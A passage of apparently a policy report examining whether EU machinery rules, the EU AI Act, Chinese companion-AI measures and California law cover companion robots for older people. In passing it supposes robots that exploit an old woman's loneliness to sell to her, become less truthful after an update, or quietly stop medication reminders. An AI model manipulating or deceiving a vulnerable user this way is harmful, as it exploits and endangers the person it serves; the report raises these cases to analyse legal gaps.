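European law comes closest to regulating a machine that keeps changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the products that need an outside assessment, including safety components whose behaviour partly or fully evolves through machine learning. The regulation's annexes extend the outside assessment to machines with such systems built in. They also require safety functions to stay within the limits of the manufacturer's risk assessment even while the machine learns, which is close to the idea of fixed limits.

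Whether the regulation covers a companion robot depends on the design. The regulation defines machinery to include powered assemblies with at least one moving part, so ElliQ might qualify because its head turns. But the regulation excludes household appliances and information technology equipment that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules. A tabletop robot may be excluded for this reason, while a wheeled robot that handles objects is more likely to be covered.

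Even for a robot it covers, the regulation concerns health and safety, not fairness to the care worker. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned update that makes the robot less truthful therefore does not qualify.

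The EU's AI Act addresses learning after release more directly. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later learning. A change does not require a new assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. But these duties are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

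Machinery is no longer among those products. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that lawmakers moved it to another part of the act, so some of the act's duties will not apply to it directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in 2027 could therefore comply with the machinery rules before those requirements exist.

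Many companion robots will not count as high-risk. Yang and colleagues note that the act places companion AI under transparency duties instead. Lee points out that it also bans AI practices that exploit vulnerability due to age or disability. The ban could cover a robot that exploits an old woman's loneliness to sell her something, but not one that gradually stops reminding her to take her tablets.

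China's rules focus on the relationship with the user. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, says they cover "emotional interaction services". A robot that holds affectionate conversations through an online service plausibly fits this description, while one that only dispenses tablets probably does not. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that providers must offer users a convenient way to exit, and must promptly identify and respond to risks to users. These duties would help Mrs Adler in a crisis or if she wanted to stop using the robot, but they would not reveal that the robot's model of her values had drifted since January.

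Yang and colleagues found that measures in California and New York mainly address chatbots and do not account for the stronger attachment that a physical body can create. California's law, as enacted in 2025, covers systems that converse in natural language and can sustain a relationship with a user. A talking robot could therefore fall under it, but the Familiar, which does not talk, probably would not. The law deals with matters such as telling users they are talking to an AI and responding to talk of suicide, but it does not require anyone to retest a robot after an update or keep its service running.

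Yang and colleagues also found no jurisdiction with a right-to-repair law for companion robots. Embodied's terms let it end the service at any time without notice, and the company told customers that the law required no specific notice period. Until the law changes, large buyers have more power than individual owners. A state agency that orders hundreds of robots can require access to logs, retesting after updates, notice of closure and deletion of data as conditions of the purchase.
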